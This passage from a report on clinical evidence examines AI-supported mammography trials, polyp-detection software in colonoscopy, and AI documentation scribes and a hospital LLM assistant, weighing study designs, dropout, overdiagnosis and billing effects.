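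The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was non-inferior to standard screening, meaning not worse by more than a margin of 20% set in advance. This required the upper confidence limit to be below 1.20. It was 1.18, but two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised it to about 1.21.

A claim that AI reduces interval cancers needs much more evidence. By the formula used earlier for the Penda trial, showing that a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 was real would take nearly 600,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had. Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that Gommers and colleagues say the study was not large enough to show superiority.

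No reader could prevent all interval cancers, because many are invisible at screening or have not yet formed. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and the radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 31%. If the same share applied in Sweden, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the comparison group would have been visible at screening, and a reduction of 11 would equal more than a third of that number.

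The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous.

| Interval cancers | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Larger than 2 cm | 38 | 48 |
| Invasive, other than luminal A | 43 | 59 |
| Triple-negative | 12 | 16 |

Luminal A has the best outlook of the subtypes, so fewer cancers of other subtypes would be good news. But even the largest difference, 43 against 59, has an interval of roughly 0.49 to 1.08, calculated the same way as the main result. Because one woman can appear in all four rows, their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems.

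One statistically significant difference was in sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420 known cancers) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355). However, sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening as a success, including any that were overdiagnosed. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from detecting more cancers at screening, and the value of that extra detection is disputed.

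### What remains unmeasured

After two years, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group. Because the women were randomly assigned, roughly the same number in each group should have had cancer. Some of the 65 extra diagnoses may be due to chance, some will be cancers that standard screening would have found at the next visit or later, and the rest are overdiagnoses.

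The next screening round should help show whether the extra cancers found with AI were mostly caught early or mostly overdiagnosed. If they were caught early, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the other group next time. If they were overdiagnosed, the two groups should have similar numbers. The comparison works only if both groups are screened the same way in that round, with or without AI. MASAI's published results cover one round.

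Even several rounds of screening may not give an agreed figure for overdiagnosis. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*, published estimates vary so much because researchers differ on whether to include in situ cancers, how long to follow women after their last screen, and how to allow for lead time (how much earlier screening finds a cancer than symptoms would).

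Any effect of AI on deaths will take longest to measure. In 2012, a British panel estimated that inviting 10,000 women aged 50 to screening for 20 years prevents 43 deaths from breast cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening*. At that rate, screening a group of 53,000 would prevent about 230 deaths over two decades, and better reading could add only a fraction of that. MASAI is too small and too recent to show an effect on deaths.

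The trial also involved 16 radiologists, one make of mammography machine and one AI product. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial had not yet assessed cost-effectiveness or long-term outcomes. In January 2026 it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Trials in Norway, Australia and the United Kingdom are under way.

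### AI in routine breast screening

Several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark have adopted AI without waiting for those trials, largely because of a shortage of radiologists, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, the largest published study of routine use, which covered 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The software, Vara MG, tags mammograms that look clearly normal. If a radiologist reads a mammogram as normal but the software rates it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert asks them to look again. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Vara employs some of the researchers.

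Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI software. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used it, and the other 201,079 women formed the comparison group. After adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a 17.6% increase (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar.

Most of the extra cancers in PRAIM, the German study, were in situ. The rate of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. In MASAI, by contrast, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive. Overdiagnosis is therefore a more serious concern in PRAIM. Its published results cover detection and recall but not interval cancers, which could be used to test for overdiagnosis.

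Another weakness is that radiologists used the software more often on mammograms it had tagged as normal, so the two groups differed from the start. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this and for which radiologists read each case. They then repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found almost no effect, as expected if the adjustment worked. This is reassuring, but less so than randomisation would have been. The study also gives a single figure for 20 months, so it can't show whether performance changed over that time.

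The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark's national programme introduced AI, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of women. The fall in false alarms is larger than in MASAI or PRAIM. These are before-and-after figures, so new machines or different radiologists may account for some of the change.

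Kelly and colleagues had longer follow-up but did not use the software in live screening. Besides the silent test in London, they ran Google's software on stored mammograms from 115,973 British women screened in 2015 and 2016, whose health records covered the next 39 months. The software flagged 25% of the women who later had an interval cancer. It marked the correct breast in 88% of these cases and the exact tumour in 58%, so it located about one in seven interval cancers. A panel of radiologists would still have had to agree before recalling a woman, so the share of interval cancers caught earlier in practice would probably be below 25%.

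Equipment also affected how many women the software would have recalled, with 10.9% on one manufacturer's newer machine and 6.3% on the older model.

### What a software update changes

MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available in December 2024, more than a year before MASAI's interval cancer results came out. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms from 2009 to 2018. The table shows how many received the top score of 10, which in MASAI would have meant a second reader.

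| Mammograms scored 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Women with a cancer found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Women with an interval cancer | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Women whom radiologists had recalled by mistake | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The newer version was clearly better at recognising cancers that radiologists had already found, but no better at recognising interval cancers, which radiologists had missed or could not have seen. A hospital that judged the update only on cancers found at screening would expect an improvement that might not benefit patients.

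The two versions also gave a score of 10 to nearly the same number of the 200 women with an interval cancer, but not always to the same women: 23 had a score of 10 only with the new version and 24 only with the old one. MASAI's result probably still applies broadly to version 2.1, but the women who benefit may be different. Larsen and colleagues used stored images from one make of machine, so they could not observe how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

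### Colonoscopy: more polyps, no evidence yet on cancer

No randomised trial has yet shown that polyp-detection software leads to fewer colorectal cancers. Far more trials have been done than in mammography, but they measure only the adenoma detection rate (ADR) and similar outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a pooled analysis of 44 trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the ADR was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it.

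The American Gastroenterological Association used this analysis for its 2025 guideline and made no recommendation for or against the software. It rated the evidence on long-term outcomes, such as colorectal cancer and deaths from it, as very low certainty.

One reason to rely on the adenoma detection rate (ADR) is that removing an adenoma during colonoscopy may prevent a cancer, whereas a mammogram can only find one early. Doctors miss about 22% to 26% of adenomas, according to Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos (2026) in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, so software could help them find more. Large studies also support the finding that each extra percentage point of ADR is associated with about a 3% lower risk of interval cancer. In the pooled trials, the software slightly raised detection of advanced neoplasia, the growths most likely to be or become cancer, from 11.5%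 to 12.7% of patients.

However, the 3% rule may not hold at every detection rate. Hsu and colleagues cite a study of people who had a colonoscopy in a stool-test screening programme. Patients of doctors with higher detection rates had a lower risk of cancer afterwards, but the risk did not differ significantly among the upper three tiers of doctors. If a doctor already finds many adenomas, finding more may therefore do little to lower patients' risk.

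The kind of adenoma detected also matters. In Hsu and colleagues' own trial in Taiwan, where the extra adenomas were mostly tiny, the adenoma detection rate was 58.5% with the software and 53.3% without it, but the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost the same (0.26 and 0.24). *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a pooled analysis of trials, also found a higher detection rate but no significant difference in advanced adenomas (risk ratio 0.97, 95% interval 0.73 to 1.29), though the interval is wide enough to include a useful gain.

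Finding extra tiny adenomas adds follow-up work, because guidelines recommend that patients with more adenomas return sooner. In the Taiwanese trial, 10.4% of patients in the software group would have been due back after three to five years under US guidelines, compared with 7.2% in the other group, or about one extra patient in every 31. Under European guidelines, which recommend a repeat at three years only in higher-risk cases, the proportions were almost the same (18.4% and 17.9%). The amount of extra work therefore depends on which guideline a health system uses.

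Some hospitals have seen no gain. A three-month trial in ordinary practice at Stanford found an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without, and the unit stopped using the software. If unaided detection falls after doctors get used to the software, as the Polish study suggested, the ADR would also be a poor guide to its value.

A trial that measured cancers would have to be very large. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 patients develop colorectal cancer in the ten years after a colonoscopy. If the 3% rule held for the software's eight extra points, about 3.9 would develop it instead, and a trial would need roughly 57,000 patients in each group to show the difference. The 44 pooled trials together had fewer than that per group. Hsu and colleagues call for long-term follow-up of patients from large trials, which national cancer registers could make affordable. If the extra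 adenomas are mostly harmless, the true effect would be smaller and a trial would need even more patients.

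## Follow-up of AI documentation tools

AI scribes affect clinicians before they affect patients. Researchers can measure the effects on clinicians within weeks, using time logs in the electronic record and surveys of exhaustion. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reports that scribe studies rarely follow clinicians for more than three months, and that most of the clinicians are volunteers.

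### Surveys after one to three months

Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, surveyed clinicians at six US health systems before they started using a scribe made by Abridge, and again 30 days later. The share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Clinicians also estimated that they spent 0.9 fewer hours a week on notes outside clinic hours.

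The study had no comparison group, so regression to the mean could explain part of the fall if clinicians volunteered in an unusually bad month. The survey may also have encouraged favourable answers, because it was not anonymous, the vendor sent it out at five of the six systems, and the follow-up questions began with "With Abridge". Some of the researchers worked for Abridge, although the two who ran the statistics took no money from it.

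Only 272 of the 451 volunteers answered both surveys, and the burnout figures cover 186 because one health system left out the burnout question. If the people who dropped out had started with the same burnout rate as those who finished and had not improved, burnout would have fallen by about eight percentage points among all volunteers instead of 13.

Two other surveys lasted about three months. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* (You, Dbouk et al., 2025) covered pilots at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and Emory Healthcare in Georgia. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita et al., 2026) followed a pilot at a medical group in Hawaii.

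| Study | Length | Answered both surveys | Burned out before | Burned out after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 30 days | 272 of 451 (60%) | 51.9% | 38.8% |
| You and colleagues (Mass General Brigham) | 84 days | 192 of 873 (22%) | 52.6% | 30.7% |
| Harvey and colleagues | 3 months | 79 of 80 (99%) | 59.5% | 50.6% |

The largest fall in burnout was at Mass General Brigham, in the study that lost the most participants. If burnout did not fall among the 681 clinicians there who did not answer both surveys, the fall across the whole pilot would be about five points, not 22. The smallest fall was in Hawaii, where nearly everyone answered, and it could be due to chance. Three studies with different questions and sample sizes cannot prove a pattern, but one would expect these results if clinicians who disliked the scribe stopped replying.

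Clinicians' own estimates of time saved are also unreliable. In Hawaii, the share who reported spending eight or more hours a week on records outside clinic fell from 32% to 8%. But in the record system's log, after-hours work among the heaviest users fell by only 3.6 minutes a day, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Randomised trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial, from November 2024 to January 2025, in which 238 physicians in 14 specialties received Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another AI scribe called Nabla, or neither. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those with DAX spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be chance. The intervals for the two products overlap so much that the trial doesn't show Nabla to be better than DAX.

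Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, but the trial counted all visits. If Nabla's whole saving came from the visits in which physicians used it, it cut writing time in those visits by about a third. Using it in every visit would not save as much per visit, because physicians presumably chose the visits where a scribe would help most.

Exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 points more with DAX than in the control group and by 0.23 points more with Nabla, though the Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance. Perceived workload showed the same pattern. So DAX, which saved no measurable time, improved how physicians felt at least as much as Nabla did. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing a note, even if it takes as long. But physicians knew which group they were in, and those who had volunteered for a scribe and not received one may have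 given more negative answers.

A second, longer trial, led by Majid Afshar, used a stepped-wedge design with 66 practitioners over 24 weeks, according to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that exhaustion fell and practitioners spent 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) less a day on documentation. Professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. The researchers saw no drift in the software. The vendor did not fund the trial, according to the slides of Afshar and Baumann (2026), *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*.

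Gong and colleagues pooled three before-and-after studies and found that the odds of burnout roughly halved on average with a scribe (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.86). The odds ratio at a new hospital would probably fall between 0.06 and 3.82, a range that includes a large increase in burnout. They rate the certainty of this evidence as low.

### A year at Kaiser Permanente

The Permanente Medical Group, which employs Kaiser Permanente's doctors in Northern California, published a follow-up of its AI scribes covering 63 weeks from October 2023 to December 2024. In that time, 7,260 physicians used a scribe in 2,576,627 visits and saved an estimated 15,791 hours of documentation compared with non-users, as Feldheim (2025) reports in *AI scribes save 15,000 hours—and restore the human side of medicine*.

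The saving averages 22 seconds per visit, or about 2.2 hours per physician over the whole period, which is two minutes a week. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports a saving of about one minute per visit from the same follow-up, but that would add up to about 43,000 hours.

The average combines very different users. According to Permanente Medicine's *AI scribes save physicians time, improve patient interactions and work satisfaction*, the top third of users made up 89% of the scribe's use and saved two and a half times as much time per note as the others. Even if these 2,420 physicians had accounted for all the hours saved, each would have gained about six minutes a week. Another 3,813 physicians used a scribe in fewer than 100 visits. Some of them had started late and others had presumably given up, but the totals don't show how many were in each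 group.

The Permanente researchers call the greater time savings of heavy users a "dose–response" effect and conclude that the group should encourage wider use. But doctors may also use the scribe more because it saves them time. Some infrequent users said that editing the draft took longer than typing the note from scratch, so encouraging them to use the scribe more might not save them any time.

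The physicians most likely to adopt the scribe had already been spending more time on notes for each appointment and seeing fewer patients a day, so they had more to gain. The group also changed vendors during the follow-up, so the results describe a scribe programme over 63 weeks, not a single product. Use kept rising after the change.

### Comparisons lasting more than a year

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a long study of the same clinicians. It compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe at five US academic centres between June 2023 and August 2025 with 6,772 who did not. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among clinicians without the scribe from the change among those with it.

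For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, time spent on notes fell by 0.11 hours among clinicians with an AI scribe and rose by 0.11 hours among the others. The scribe seems to have saved 0.22 hours, or 13 minutes, which became 16 minutes after adjustment. A before-and-after study of the users alone would have found only half of the unadjusted saving. Such a study can also overstate the saving. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* found that median note time per appointment fell by 0.5 minutes in the pilot group, but it also fell by 0.2 minutes among controls.

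Total time in the record fell by 13 minutes, less than the time saved on notes, so clinicians spent some of that saved time on other work in the record. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, says that savings of this size probably don't fully explain the falls in burnout that surveys have found.

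To account for dropout, Rotenstein and colleagues counted everyone who received a scribe as a user, including those who never opened it. This prevents enthusiastic users from making the results look better than they were. They report that 32% of the 1,809 clinicians used the scribe in at least half their visits, but this counts 452 clinicians with no usage data as below that threshold. Among those with data, the share was 43%.

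The estimates extend to 16 months after adoption but are reliable only for about the first five. The later months depend on the few clinicians who started early, who may be more enthusiastic than the rest, so the estimates could stay steady even if the benefit is fading for others. The averages also don't show how many clinicians had stopped using the scribe after a year.

### Billing

AI scribes may increase what physicians bill. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, followed 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, from January 2023 to April 2025. They measured billing in relative value units, the points Medicare uses to set payment for a service. Physicians with a scribe billed 1.81 more units a week than those without one, worth about $3,044 a year, and the gap widened over the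 year after adoption.

The increase came partly from 0.8 more visits a week and partly from slightly higher billing per visit. Fuller notes may let physicians charge for work that they used to leave undocumented, or may support a higher charge for the same care. Insurers did not reject more claims, but they judge a claim largely by what the note contains, so this doesn't show which explanation is right. Holmgren and colleagues leave the question open. A hospital would count the extra income as a benefit of the scribe, but insurers and patients pay for it.

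### Errors and longer notes

Notes tend to get longer when clinicians use AI documentation tools. In Hawaii, the average note among heavy users grew by 7%, from 5,741 to 6,121 characters, and *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a rapid review, found increases in other studies too. Length alone is a poor measure of quality. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that clinicians at 14 emergency departments copied forward less text from older notes and had notes ready hours sooner for the next clinician.

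Evidence on errors comes mostly from the clinicians who signed the notes. In the three-arm trial, physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". The Hawaiian clinicians rated 494 notes, gave 87% of them one of the top two marks for accuracy, and left 21% unedited. A clinician who overlooks an invented symptom will rate the note as accurate, so these ratings can't be used to find the errors that matter most. During Kaiser Permanente's pilot, reviewers gave a sample of 35 transcripts an average score of 48 out of 50, but a sample that small could miss an uncommon, serious error. The organisation kept a feedback loop for quality as it expanded the programme, and its paper *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* calls this loop key to safe deployment.

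Researchers do not know whether clinicians check drafts less carefully after months of good ones. None of the studies that Gong and colleagues reviewed used a validated instrument to measure this complacency. Editing logs could provide evidence, and *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) used them for 1,295 clinicians in a European health system.

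Edit logs are hard to interpret because clinicians edit less both when drafts improve and when they stop reading them. Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts contain a serious error in the first month, and clinicians correct eight. A year later, a better version makes serious errors in only five of every 100 drafts, but clinicians have come to trust it and correct only two. The log shows fewer edits, yet the number of signed notes with a serious error has risen from two to three in every 100.

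To detect this, someone other than the signing clinician has to compare notes with recordings soon after the visit. The vendor in Hawaii deletes recordings after 30 days. Under that policy, a hospital that starts checking in its second year cannot compare the first year's notes with the recordings.

### Effects on patients

Patients have reported little change. In Hawaii, 92.6% of patients whose clinicians used the tool heavily said before the pilot that the clinician had definitely listened carefully, and 93.2% said so during it. The difference could easily be due to chance, though the initial score left little room for improvement. The rapid review also found no significant difference in satisfaction, although the emergency department study found higher scores for listening. Of 118 patients who answered Kaiser Permanente's survey, 47% thought their doctor had looked at the screen less.

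*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, from December 2025, notes that no study had yet measured how AI scribes affect clinical outcomes or error rates. If a scribe leaves an allergy out of a patient's record, the omission might harm the patient years later in another hospital, where nobody would connect the harm with the scribe.

### A hospital assistant after its pilot

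The same Belgian paper reports on a different kind of documentation tool, an LLM that searches the patient's record, summarises it and drafts text when a clinician asks. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels runs the model on its own servers, so no vendor can replace it without notice. After a one-month pilot with senior doctors, the hospital opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people used it between 8 May and 13 October 2025.

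Use of the assistant during the pilot was a poor guide to later use. The 28 pilot volunteers held 482 conversations in a month, about 17 each. The 1,028 later users held 14,910 in just over five months, fewer than three each per month, although some had joined late. The paper counts 561 of them (54.6%) as active because they used the assistant at least weekly from their first conversation onwards. This definition would include people who first tried it in the last week, so the figure overstates how many kept using it for long.

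The pilot and general use also differed in what people used it for. In a quarter of pilot conversations, people asked for possible diagnoses. In general use, 11% of conversations were for help with clinical decisions, 37% were to find a particular fact in the record, and 21% were to draft notes. An evaluation based on the pilot's questions would have given too much weight to diagnosis and too little to finding facts.

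Longer notes could make that search harder. For each question, the assistant reads at most 20 of the hospital's own documents, up to a total of 50,000 characters. About eight notes as long as the Hawaiian ones would fit within that limit.

Clinicians could rate each answer, but they did so less often as the assistant spread. Users rated 5.8% of answers in the pilot and fewer than 1% afterwards, when 90 ratings were positive and 100 negative. The Belgian team attributes the higher pilot rate to keen volunteers who knew they were being studied. Because people choose which answers to rate, the low rate doesn't mean that users were content, and the nearly even split doesn't mean that half the answers were bad. In the pilot, users who gave a reason for a complaint most often said that the assistant had left something out, which they could notice only if they already knew the record. The team suggests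 reviewing random samples of conversations instead of relying on ratings.
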